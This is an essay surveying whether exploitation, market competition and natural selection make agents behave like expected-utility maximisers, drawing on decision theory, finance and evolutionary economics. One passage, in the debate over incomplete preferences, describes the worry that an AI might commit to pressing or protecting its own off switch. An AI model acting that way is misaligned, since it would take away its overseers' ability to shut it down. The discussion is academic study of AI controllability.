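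Thornley proved that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent gave up A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy could make it act against its preferences only by forbidding B, because A is better than B, and leaving C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, A is then better than C too. An agent that looked ahead would have seen that B and C were both worse than A and kept A.

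The policy requires memory, because an agent that gave up the egg and the dollar for the album must refuse the egg alone, while one that began with the album may accept it. Bales suspects that a money pump for completeness still works when the aim is only to model an AI's behaviour, but does not argue this in detail. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so those axioms also lose support if it fails.

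### Does the policy make preferences complete after all?

The objection started a long argument among AI safety researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had developed Omohundro's argument in several essays, replied that a trader could swap the unranked goods in whichever direction completes a money pump, since the agent would have no reason to object. Thornley answered that the policy gives it a reason. Yudkowsky also compared an agent with gaps in its preferences to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. Thornley replied that an agent could be arbitrarily powerful and still have gaps between some of its options.

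Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought Thornley gave too much weight to an unstated assumption, because informal descriptions of theorems always leave some assumptions out. But completeness is part of what the argument is supposed to establish about advanced AI, so assuming it leaves much of the conclusion unsupported.

Thornley conceded more on the requirement that agents know their offers in advance. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it might pick C, then pay a cent to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, which it could have had for free. An agent that knew about these offers in advance would avoid this, but Thornley came to doubt that we can assume such foresight when predicting what advanced AI will do.

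John Wentworth once argued that incomplete preferences are harmless, using the example of an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, anchovy or mushroom, and never trades. In *Why Not Subagents*, he and David Lorell reversed that view and argued that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies. One can think of an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a veto and can gain by making a bargain.

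Suppose an agent collects eggs and albums, and accepts a swap only when it makes neither collection worse. A coin toss will decide which swap it is offered. Heads brings a swap that improves the eggs by three units and worsens the albums by one, and tails brings the reverse. The agent will refuse either swap and gain nothing. If it committed beforehand to accepting whichever swap came up, each collection would gain an expected 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 unit. But an agent that keeps this commitment is trading one collection off against the other, and its choices look like those of a maximiser that values a unit of one at between a third of a unit and three units of the other.

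In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen answered with a rule for choosing whole plans. At each point, the agent picks any plan that its preferences allow, unless another allowed plan beat it at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. In the coin-toss case, the agent would plan to accept both swaps, because that plan beats refusing them by every standard it has.

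Petersen also asks whether such an agent gradually fills the gaps in its preferences, which he calls trammelling. The answer depends on what the agent foresees. Petersen argues that its preferences need not change if it knows which choices may come. He imagines a hungry, thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but it still does not prefer hay to water.

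Unforeseen options can cause some trammelling. Suppose the agent gave up the egg and the dollar for the album, and a trader then unexpectedly offers the egg alone. The agent now has to keep the album, even though it cannot rank the two. Petersen proves that such trammelling has a limit. If the options are sorted into groups so that the agent can compare everything within a group and nothing across groups, at least one option per group stays unranked against the others, however many choices the agent faces. With eggs and albums, the agent can always choose freely between the best egg and the best album.

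Wentworth replied that the rule merely moves the trammelling to the start, because the agent picks a plan and then behaves as though it had the complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen answered that the agent might pick differently if given the same choice again, so one choice does not reveal a ranking. Both points are correct. Such an agent can be indistinguishable from a maximiser in a single run, but over many runs it looks more like an agent that draws a utility function at random and then follows it.

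The dispute matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use gaps in preference to keep AI systems under control. An AI with no preference between being shut down early and being shut down late would have no reason to use resources to press or protect its off switch. Wentworth worries that such an AI might commit at the outset to a plan that includes pressing or protecting the switch.

It is also unsettled how agents with gaps in their preferences should gamble. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, and somebody adds a dollar to the left-hand box. Both boxes offer the same chances of egg and album, but only the left one has the dollar, so it seems the obvious choice. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025), argue that the agent should prefer it. The opposing principle lets the agent have no preference,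 because however the coin lands, it is comparing an egg with an album, and the dollar does not settle that comparison.

### If any behaviour maximises something, what does the theorem predict?

Even if the theorem applies to an AI system, we may be unable to predict anything from it, because some utility function will always fit what the system does. Bales observes that even the seemingly irrational agent that paid three cents to get its own apple back can be described as preferring a pear at the first moment, a quince at the second and an apple at the third. Its preferences are not circular when outcomes are distinguished by time in this way.

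Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), used this fact against a common argument that a superintelligent system would satisfy the axioms, therefore maximise expected utility, and therefore seek power. Shah imagines a robot that does nothing but twitch. It maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly the twitches it makes and 0 to everything else. Being a maximiser in this sense does not make it pursue anything. To predict that an AI will gather resources, one must also assume that it cares about outcomes in the world, which does not follow from the theorem.

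*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) extends the point to useful systems. A utility function can cover an agent's actions as well as the resulting state of the world, so an AI trader could care how it makes its money as well as how much it makes. The essay argues that in theory such agents can be as competitive as one likes.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2021) replied to Shah that although every behaviour is logically compatible with some utility function, some behaviours may still be much more likely than others, and forecasts depend on those probabilities. Grace also argued that a system may have conflicting preferences even when an observer can make sense of its behaviour, and that this conflict gives the system a reason to change.

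Grace's example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to pay $7 for one that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week, and its user can't attend the morning classes it paid extra for. If the program wants its user to have a good membership and more money, but weighs these inconsistently from one deal to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to correct itself if it can notice the waste. One could also say that it wanted exactly this series of deals, in which case it wasted nothing.

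Grace identifies three ways in which inconsistency might decline: the agent might reform itself, its makers or a selection process might favour consistent designs, or consistent agents might win in competition. Grace expects self-reform to be modest. For example, an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a price of about twelve rather than acquire a taste for some elaborate sequence of purchases. It will still want balls but waste fewer of them, so it will pursue its goal more effectively.

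In the discussion of Grace's essay, Shah largely agreed, provided that the agent already has some goals. Consistency can then turn weak goals into strong ones. He doubts the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all, because a very capable expert system might answer questions without caring about anything. Grace accepted that the pressure probably does not act on a system without goals, and that nobody knows how strong it is elsewhere. People still choose inconsistently in Allais's problem after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution.

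In the same discussion, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that Grace's reply depends on preferences inside the agent, which nobody can explain well except as tendencies to behave in certain ways. Ngo compares utility to the health points of a video-game character, which dies when the number reaches zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and a similar score might help doctors decide whom to treat first. But a doctor who tried to build an artificial liver by maximising its health points would learn nothing about cells or metabolism. Similarly, a utility function may summarise an agent's choices well and still be no guide to the concepts, instincts and desires that produce them.

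### Would a capable AI avoid exploitation?

Bales separates three claims in the argument from exploitation and rejects all three as stated. The claims are that a rival can exploit any agent that breaks an axiom, that advanced AI will not be exploitable, and that knowing an AI acts like a maximiser helps to predict what it will do. The first fails because an agent can break the continuity axiom without being exploitable. The third fails for the reason Shah gives, unless one already knows something about the AI's utility function.

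Suppose an AI considers some disaster so bad that it would pay a penny to remove any risk of it, whether one in ten or one in a billion. This violates the continuity axiom but doesn't guarantee the AI a loss, since each penny buys a lower risk. If a swindler demanded £100 not to cause the disaster, the AI would still have to consider whether the threat was genuine and whether the £100 would reduce the risk of the disaster more if spent elsewhere.

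The second claim, that advanced AI will avoid exploitation, is the one that bears on selection. Developers will work hard to make such systems competent, and exploitable preferences seem incompetent. But Bales points out that company boards also face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director's preferences can be consistent, but the board as a whole prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards keep voting anyway, presumably because such cycles seldom cause trouble or because voting has advantages that outweigh them.

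More intelligence might make an agent's preferences less orderly. Bales cites the observation that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. An agent that notices more differences between situations has more preferences to keep consistent.

The benefits of immunity to money pumps also depend on how others take advantage of an agent. A swindler who wants to run one must learn the agent's preferences and obtain the goods to trade. Most real exploitation works differently. Fraudsters lie, employers use their bargaining power, and well-informed investors profit from badly informed ones. All these methods work on an agent whose preferences satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory.

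Immunity to exploitation also takes effort that the agent could have put into something else, such as getting better at spotting fraud or understanding the stock market. Calculating expected utility takes effort too. If thirty yes-or-no facts matter to a decision, the agent must consider more than a billion possible states of the world. It can group them into a few broad cases, but it then loses detail that might matter. Acting as if it had done the full calculation is no easier in general, because something in the agent must still produce the right choices.

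Removing circular preferences has a further drawback for an AI that designs its successor. Suppose the AI has the same circular preferences as the agent in the money pump, and builds a successor that shares them except that it likes quinces more than apples. This breaks the circle, so nobody can money-pump the successor. But the successor will pay to swap an apple for a quince, which the original AI considers a bad trade because it likes apples more.

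Bales concludes that exploitation probably pushes AI systems some way towards acting like maximisers, mainly in situations that they often face and where someone is likely to exploit them. Researchers can test part of this prediction by measuring how consistent language models' preferences are.

### How much would a successful argument prove?

Even a perfect argument from exploitation would show only that an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility. An agent that always takes the fruit that comes first on a fixed list, with quince above pear and pear above apple, has complete and transitive preferences between fruits. No trader can exploit it through a cycle of trades, yet it never predicts or calculates anything. Such a list could be built into an animal as a reflex, or arise from an affective state that makes one smell more attractive than another. Bales accepts this limit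 and defends no claim about the internal structure of AI systems, because predicting their behaviour does not require such a claim.

How strongly selection acts against a flaw depends on how much the flaw costs to find. The fruit trader can extract at most a dollar from an agent that has only a dollar. If discovering the circle takes $20 worth of work, nobody will bother, and the agent can keep its preferences indefinitely. But if a million copies of the same AI are running, a rival that finds the flaw once can take up to a million dollars. The calculation also changes if rivals can read the AI's code, a possibility that Bales raises but does not explore. An agent can lose money even without a rival if ordinary price changes lead it round the circle, but that would put pressure only on the flaws that such changes expose.

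## Do competitive markets leave only maximisers?

Long before writers on AI, economists argued that competition would remove such flaws. Critics of the textbook theory of the firm had objected that managers lack the information and tools to maximise profit. As Blume and Easley recount in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), economists at Chicago replied after the Second World War that market forces would favour the firms that acted most like profit maximisers, whatever their managers were thinking.

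### From profitable firms to profit maximisers

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, made a modest version of the claim. To survive, a firm only has to make some profit, however it comes about, and do better than its actual rivals. It doesn't have to make the largest possible profit. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Someone who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, and might mistake the travellers on it for careful planners.

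A firm's long life is also weak evidence of good planning. In an example that Alchian takes from the mathematician Émile Borel, a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. A firm that has lasted a century may have been equally lucky, and we can't tell without knowing how many firms started out. Alchian thought that real firms copy what seems to have worked for others rather than act at random, and that customary mark-ups and accounting ratios arise this way.

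Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in 1953. He argued that a firm will prosper when its behaviour happens to be consistent with maximising returns and lose resources when it isn't, whether the firm acts from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot". He concluded that economists may treat firms as maximisers. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, calls this the extreme form of the argument. Yet Friedman claimed only that surviving firms behave as if they maximise, and he allowed that they may act from habit.

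The economist Sidney Winter examined Friedman's claim in a dissertation finished in 1964. Winter recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016) that, in simple models of an evolving industry, the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. For example, selection works only if behaviour persists. A firm that hits on the best price by chance this year is no more likely than other firms to find it next year, so giving it more capital does not spread good pricing. If a firm sets prices by a routine, it repeats its behaviour, and the routine becomes more common as the firm grows.

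Winter and Richard Nelson built their 1982 book, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, on firms of this kind, which have capabilities and decision rules and search for better ones. According to Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), one of Nelson and Winter's models supports Friedman. If prices are fixed and every firm has the same technology, profit maximisers accumulate earnings fastest and come to dominate. But Nelson and Winter noticed that market conditions can change which rules are most profitable. Running a factory at full capacity may pay well while few firms do it, but badly once those firms have grown enough to push prices down. Blume and Easley later showed that such feedback can prevent an industry from settling down, and that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

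Maximisers face a further danger when profits are random. In a model by Dutta and Radner, a firm serves its owners best by maximising the expected value of its dividends, with later dividends counting for less. Such a firm pays out whatever it holds above a certain reserve, so a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt it. Firms that hold more back are worth less to their owners but have some chance of lasting for ever. If new firms are varied enough, almost all the surviving old firms will eventually be ones that did not maximise profits.

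Selection can even work against skill. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's results depend on skill and luck, luck tends to persist, and extreme luck is fairly common. Over time, the best results come more from luck than from skill, and selection may favour less skilled firms.

### Which traders does a market select?

Financial markets are a simpler case, because trading itself moves wealth from some participants to others. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, ask which traders still have any wealth in the long run. They start with complete markets, where traders can bet on every event that matters to them. If the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, survival depends only on patience and the accuracy of beliefs. In the simplest case, where the same probabilities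 apply in every period, each trader has a survival index:

log β − Σ p log(p/q), summed over the possible events.

Here β measures patience, as the weight the trader gives to next period's consumption relative to this period's. p is the true probability of an event, and q is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct, and it grows as they become less accurate. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market ends up with nothing.

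Suppose an event has a probability of 0.6 in every period, and two traders invest $100 each. Both have logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. They therefore divide their money in proportion to their beliefs. The first trader believes the correct probability and puts $60 on the event and $40 against it. The second thinks the chances are even and puts $50 on each side. They then split the $200 in proportion to what each put on the outcome that occurred. If the event happens, the first trader receives 200 × 60/110 = $109 and the second receives $91. If it doesn't, they receive $89 and $111.

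The accurate trader's wealth, as a multiple of the other's, therefore goes up by a factor of 1.2 when the event happens and down by a factor of 0.8 when it doesn't. On average, its logarithm changes by

0.6 × log 1.2 + 0.4 × log 0.8 ≈ 0.02.

The mistaken trader's wealth falls relative to the accurate trader's by about 2% a period. If the event happens in 60 of 100 periods, the accurate trader ends up about seven and a half times as rich as the mistaken one.

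Greater patience can offset this. Traders with logarithmic utility save a share β of their wealth each period and consume the rest. If the accurate trader saves 95% and the mistaken one 98%, the mistaken trader gains about 3.1% a period by saving more and loses 2% through its beliefs, so it eventually owns almost all the wealth.

The price of a bet in this market is an average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. It begins at 0.55 in the example and moves towards 0.6 if the traders are equally patient. In *The Market Organism* (2006), Blume and Easley point out that the price changes exactly as the forecast of someone using Bayes' rule would, if each trader's share of the wealth were treated as the probability that the trader is right. The market produces this forecast without anyone calculating it. But the forecast can be no better than that of the best-informed trader, so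 if the traders' only beliefs are 0.5 and 0.65, the price settles at 0.65.

Every trader in this model already maximises expected utility, so the theorem shows which maximisers survive but cannot show that markets favour maximisers over other agents. Maximising expected utility also places few limits on how a trader forecasts. Blume and Easley prove that any rule for forecasting the next event from past events, however foolish, is consistent with updating some set of initial beliefs by Bayes' rule.

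A model by Condie comes closer to a contest between maximisers and others. Some of its traders dislike unknown odds. They consider a range of probabilities and judge each investment by its expected utility under the worst of them, which violates expected utility theory. In a complete market where total resources are constant, these traders can survive beside accurate expected-utility maximisers by taking no risks. If total resources vary and the true probabilities lie inside the range they consider, they vanish, because they either miss the return that others earn for bearing risk or behave like maximisers with mistaken beliefs. This gives the as-if reading some support, though the losers also maximise something and their rivals have correct beliefs.

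The theorem can fail when markets are incomplete. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two traders can save only by buying a single asset. One correctly expects it to double their money each period, while the other expects it to triple and therefore saves more. They begin with equal resources, but by period ten the accurate trader has only about 2.5% of their combined wealth. If the market allowed bets on the asset's return, the accurate trader could take the optimist's money instead.

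### When maximising is fatal

Suppose an agent can stake any share of its wealth, at even odds, on an event with a 0.6 chance of happening. Each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average, so an agent that maximises expected wealth stakes everything every time. Its chance of having any money left after ten bets is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This policy still gives the highest expected wealth, because $100 becomes $102,400 in the rare case that the agent wins all ten bets.

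The table shows what happens to a gambler who starts with $100. Six wins and four losses is the most likely result of ten bets.

| Share staked each time | Average wealth after ten bets | Wealth after six wins and four losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $122 | $116 |
| 20% | $148 | $122 |
| 40% | $216 | $98 |
| 100% | $619 | $0 |

A gambler that always stakes a share f of its wealth has a long-run growth rate of 0.6 × log(1 + f) + 0.4 × log(1 − f) per bet. This rate peaks at about 2%, when f is 0.2. The accurate trader gained on the mistaken one at the same rate, because staking 20% at even odds has the same effect as putting 60% of one's wealth on the event and 40% against it. At a stake of 40%, the expected gain is still positive, but the gambler's wealth shrinks in the long run.

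An agent with logarithmic utility will calculate that it should stake 20%. This policy is called the Kelly rule, after a 1956 paper by J. L. Kelly. A gambler that stakes 20% out of habit will have the same wealth as the calculating agent after any series of bets. As with the foragers, calculating is worthwhile only if the chances change often enough for its benefits to outweigh the resources it uses.

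In a market, the odds also depend on what the other traders do, but Blume and Easley found a similar result when they compared rules for saving and investing directly. If one trader's rule gives the highest expected growth in share of total wealth, that trader eventually owns everything. A trader with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs follows such a rule, provided nobody else saves a larger fraction of their wealth. Traders who maximise other utility functions may see their wealth grow more slowly, and can lose everything to traders whose rules no expected-utility maximiser would follow.

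The rule that wins in a competitive market can be very simple. Amir, Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé studied traders who ignore current prices when they divide their money among assets. Under certain conditions, a trader who invests in proportion to the assets' expected relative payoffs drives out all the others. This rule is a heuristic because it ignores prices that every trader can see, although using it requires knowing the expected payoffs.

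The advantage of logarithmic utility is compatible with the theorem that attitudes to risk make no difference to survival in complete markets. The theorem covers only traders for whom a little more consumption becomes enormously valuable as their consumption approaches zero. These traders would never risk everything, so the theorem excludes the gambler that maximises expected wealth. They also choose how much to save, so a trader whose investments grow slowly can make up for it by saving more.

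### Can mistaken traders survive?

Noise traders trade on signals that carry no information. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued in papers published in 1990 and 1991 that they might survive in competition with better-informed traders. These noise traders also maximise expected utility, but with mistaken beliefs. In the 1990 model, they can earn higher average returns because they take more risk. That model fixes their numbers, though, so it cannot show whether they would last. The 1991 paper argues that overconfident traders can come to dominate as a group even though any one of them will probably fail.

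Blume and Easley object that prices in the 1991 model do not respond to the traders' actions, which prevents accurate traders from profiting from the others' mistakes. They also argue that the claim about the group depends on having infinitely many traders. For example, if a thousand all-or-nothing gamblers start with $100 each and bet on separate events, about six are left after ten bets, with roughly $600,000 between them. A thousand gamblers staking 20% have about $148,000 in total after the same ten bets. After twenty bets, the chance that any of the all-or-nothing gamblers is left is below 4%. With infinitely many of them, some would always survive, and the group's wealth would grow by 20% a bet forever.

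Mistaken traders have better prospects in an economy that grows without limit. Suppose total consumption grows by 5% a period, and two equally patient traders have the beliefs of 0.6 and 0.5 from the earlier example. The accurate trader has logarithmic utility, while the mistaken trader's utility is the square root of its consumption, which flattens more slowly as consumption rises. Expecting to be richer later therefore discourages the mistaken trader less from saving. This adds about 2.4% a period to its survival index, more than the 2% it loses through its beliefs, so the mistaken trader takes over the market.

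The cost of information may also keep well-informed traders from driving out the rest. In a model by Sciubba, traders have to pay for information, and those who go without it survive. Blume and Easley find that even among traders who learn by Bayes' rule and eventually reach the truth, those with more unknown quantities to estimate learn more slowly and lose everything to the others. So a more complex model of the world can be a handicap even when it is correct.

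Massari (2014), in *Market Selection in Large Economies*, finds that learning can put traders at a disadvantage in a complete market with an unlimited variety of traders. One group learns by Bayes' rule. Each trader in the other group has a fixed opinion about how likely an event is, and together they hold every possible opinion. With logarithmic utility, both groups survive. The learners take over if utility flattens faster than that, and vanish if it flattens more slowly. They vanish because most of the traders with fixed opinions think prices are wrong and save more to profit from this, and those whose opinions happen to fit events grow rich. Prices still become accurate, even though the remaining traders never revise their opinions.

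## Why did natural selection not build animals that calculate fitness?

Natural selection has favoured animals that leave more descendants for over half a billion years, much longer than any market has selected among firms. Yet hardly any animal seems to aim at having descendants. Animals want food, warmth, safety and mates, and people use contraception to have sex without having children. Hanson expects an abstract desire for descendants to replace these proxies eventually. Since the 1990s a few economists have asked why it has not done so already. They conclude that an animal with little information and limited foresight often leaves more descendants if it wants the proxies instead.

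### A utility function without probabilities

In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), the economist Arthur Robson models an individual that has to learn which of two options is better. Decision theorists call this problem a two-armed bandit, because it is like choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each choice brings some amount of food, and each amount of food brings offspring at a certain rate. The individual does best if the utility it attaches to each amount of food matches that rate.

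In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, the philosopher Jack Vromen describes a rule for choosing between two options that requires no beliefs about probabilities. The individual first alternates between the options and keeps a running total of the difference in utility. Once the total passes a fixed threshold, the individual chooses the leading option from then on.

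Suppose the forager's utilities of 0, 8 and 10 for no food, 50 calories and 100 calories are proportional to the offspring that each amount of food brings. The forager goes to the berries one day and the seeds the next. Each pair of visits moves its tally towards the seeds by 1.2 points on average, although a single pair can move it the other way. If the threshold is 50 points, the forager decides after about 43 visits to each patch and picks the seeds at least 98 times in 100. A forager that tallied calories instead would usually choose the berries and have fewer offspring.

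This forager has something like a utility function inside it, but it never predicts what either patch will bring, so it does not plan and falls short of the explicit reading. Robson also proves the converse, that if any rule leads to the best result for every possible pair of options, the same utility function is implicit in the choices it produces. This converse supports only the as-if reading.

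*The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, a survey article by Robson (2001), cites a 1978 experiment in which great tits chose between two food sources with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food early to find out which source was better, and their total came within 5% of the theoretical maximum. Reaching the exact maximum in such problems often takes a far more complicated strategy than coming close to it.

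### Why not want offspring and nothing else?

An animal could in principle use Robson's rule by counting its offspring instead of valuing its food, but it would have too few offspring to learn from. Robson and Robalino (2025) give an example in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Option A brings two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise. Option B brings two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An individual that tries each option once, then commits to whichever did better, tossing a coin if they tie, will choose B a third of the time.

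An individual born with a taste for A never makes this mistake. It has 1.67 offspring on average, compared with 1.56 for the individual that experiments. After ten generations, the first lineage is about twice as large as the second. The inherited taste reflects a much larger sample than one individual's experiments, because it spread through the results of many ancestors' choices.

Robson compares this to the chess program Deep Blue. The program was designed to win, but it could search only a limited number of moves ahead, so it scored the positions it reached by the pieces left and how well they were placed. Designers can estimate such scores from many complete games. A bishop is valuable only because it helps to win, but a program that scored only wins and losses would have no basis for choosing most of its moves.

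This explains why animals need proxies, but a planner could treat the proxies as estimates and still want only offspring. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) ask why we value food for its own sake. They distinguish two kinds of fact. Some, like the energy value of fatty food, hold for thousands of generations. An individual could hardly establish these in one lifetime, but selection can spread tastes that fit them. Others, like where the food is today, are local and temporary. The individual can observe these, but selection is too slow to respond to them.

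Economists compare the situation to a firm whose owner cannot follow its daily business and so gives the manager incentives. The comparison is only a metaphor, since nobody designs an animal's tastes. It does identify two cases in which tastes for food would be unnecessary. If individuals knew both kinds of facts, wanting offspring alone would lead them to the best action. If they inherited the right response to every possible local circumstance, they would be automatons and would not need to weigh anything. Rayo and Robson think real animals are mostly in between, and prove that under certain conditions the following utility function leads to the best action given both kinds of facts:

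U = y + α(x),

where y is the number of offspring, x is the action, such as how long to forage, and α(x) is an additional liking for the action itself.

Suppose that foraging for x hours adds bx to an animal's fitness and subtracts x²/2, where b is the benefit of an hour's foraging. The best choice is then to forage for b hours, but the animal has to estimate b. Its surroundings suggest that b is 4, while its ancestors' experience suggests 8. If both sources are equally reliable, the best estimate is 6. An animal that wanted only offspring and judged b by its surroundings would stop after four hours. If it also had a liking for foraging equal to 8x − x²/2, it would forage for six. The same liking works for any local estimate. For example, an animal that sees signs of unusual plenty and estimates b at 10 will forage for nine hours, halfway between 10 and 8.

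The animal that forages for six hours expects a fitness of 4 × 6 − 18 = 6, although it expects 8 from stopping after four hours. It continues because it enjoys foraging as well as wanting offspring. On the better estimate, six hours bring a fitness of 18 and four hours only 16, so its enjoyment of foraging leaves it with more offspring.

An evolved taste stops increasing fitness when the conditions it evolved under no longer hold. Rayo and Robson point out that people had fewer children as their incomes rose, and that we now readily give up expected offspring for other goods.

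### Tastes that correct mistaken beliefs

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, study the same problem in an individual that misjudges its evidence. The individual can accept or reject an opportunity, such as a chance to eat. It estimates its chance of surviving to reproduce in each case, and δ is the estimated chance if it accepts minus the estimated chance if it rejects. Success has a utility of 1, and eating has an extra utility of y. The individual therefore eats whenever

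y + δ > 0.

Suppose an animal values success, and also values eating for its own sake by an amount y. The best value of y is zero if the animal processes its evidence perfectly, but almost never zero if it makes errors. For example, a well-fed animal that underestimates the risk of famine might put its chance of survival at 0.80 if it crosses open ground to eat and 0.85 if it stays hidden. If y is 0.1, eating is worth 0.90 to the animal, so it eats anyway. Natural selection can adjust the strength of an appetite fairly easily through small random changes, but it is much harder for it to produce an animal that is born understanding how often famines come.

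The best y therefore covers only the part of the value of eating that the animal's own reasoning misses, and only in close decisions, because a small change in appetite does not change the choice when one option looks far better. Samuelson and Swinkels add that an animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it does not need a separate liking for courtship.

Temptation also has a function in their model. If hunting conditions change every few years while the danger of famine stays much the same for thousands, a hunter can judge fairly reliably that today is a bad day to hunt, but less reliably that food is plentiful and it doesn't need to eat. A strong liking for steak would send the hunter out on dangerous days, while a weak one would let it pass up meat already in front of it. It does better with a moderate liking for steak and some discomfort at leaving a visible steak uneaten.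 The discomfort overrides its poor judgment about eating without affecting its more reliable judgment about hunting.

People who avoid a restaurant because they expect to be tempted feel this conflict. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that it would have been useful even in the environment we evolved in, so it is not just a result of the environment having changed. They also suggest that selection should make us especially afraid of dangers we cannot safely learn about from experience.

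### Why satisfaction differs from what we expected

People who think about moving to California expect to be considerably happier there, but Californians are no happier than other Americans. Psychologists distinguish the utility that guides a choice from the utility a person experiences afterwards. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, show how selection could produce a gap between the two. They assume that feelings have a limited range, because the brain has to produce them physically. They also assume that an individual cannot reliably tell very similar feelings apart.

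Suppose that the fitness of possible outcomes runs from 0 to 100, feelings run from 0 to 1, and an individual confuses options whose feelings are less than 0.1 apart. If feelings rise evenly with fitness, it confuses options less than 10 points of fitness apart. Suppose it then moves to a place where all its options lie between 60 and 80. If the whole range of feeling adjusts to cover those 20 points, it can tell apart options that differ by only 2 points, so it makes better choices. An individual that stays behind, with options between 20 and 40, benefits in the same way if its feelings adjust to cover that range.

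After the adjustment, however, an outcome of 70 for the person who moved and an outcome of 30 for the person who stayed both feel like 0.5. Someone who foresaw this would have no reason to move. Selection therefore favours people who expect 70 to feel much better than 30 and are surprised afterwards. They consistently overestimate how much moving will improve their satisfaction, and they have more offspring as a result.

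### Planners that starve

These economic models describe what an ideal process of selection would produce. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, ran a version with simulated agents. They fixed how an agent learned, gave it thousands of reward functions in turn, and measured which one led to the highest fitness. Fitness was the amount of food the agent ate during its life, but the agent tried to increase only its reward.

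The first environment was a grid of 36 squares with two boxes, each in a corner that varied from life to life. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened it, the food was available for one step and then escaped. An open box had a one in ten chance of closing at each step. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 rewards, averaging the results over 200 environments.

The best reward was high for eating and also favoured opening boxes. An agent with this reward ran back and forth between the two boxes and ate from both. An agent with the best reward based on eating alone mostly waited beside one box for it to close. In another version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The agent with the broader reward played with the boxes during that time, so it already knew how to reach and open them when food arrived.

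The second experiment bears more directly on the explicit reading because its agent planned its actions. The agent moved around a grid of nine squares arranged as three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one corridor. Whenever the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent could see a worm only when they were on the same square. At every step, the agent updated a model of its world, calculated the best plan according to that model, and carried out the plan's next action. But the model treated what the agent currently saw as all there was to know, so the agent could not remember which corridors it had already checked.

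Singh and colleagues compared different combinations of two rewards, one for eating and one for doing something the agent had not done recently in the same place. The second reward was 1 − 1/c, where c was the number of steps since the agent last took that action there. The table shows the average number of worms eaten in a life of 10,000 steps.

| What the agent was rewarded for | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
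|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best combination | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent that planned its actions to maximise fitness itself ate far less than one that moved at random. It usually got stuck because its model predicted food in places where it had found food before. The best agent had the same faulty model, but a reward for novelty, weighted nearly seven times as heavily as eating, kept it searching.

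Singh and colleagues attribute the advantage to the agents' limitations. With enough time, a stationary environment and a good enough representation of it, a reward only for eating would have led the box agent to the best behaviour. By a rough calculation, an agent in the corridors that knew the layout and remembered where it had looked would need about nine steps per worm, so it could eat more than 1,100 in the same lifetime with a reward only for eating. Curiosity was a poor substitute for the missing memory, though it made up for part of it.

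### What do the economic models leave out?

Vromen's main objection is that Robson assumes what his models are meant to explain. The individual in the bandit problem already has feelings of satisfaction that match its rate of reproduction, and it can tally them accurately over many trials. Vromen doubts that even modern people could do this without mistakes. He concludes that Robson has shown why reasoning is useful to creatures that already have utilities, but not why utilities evolved.

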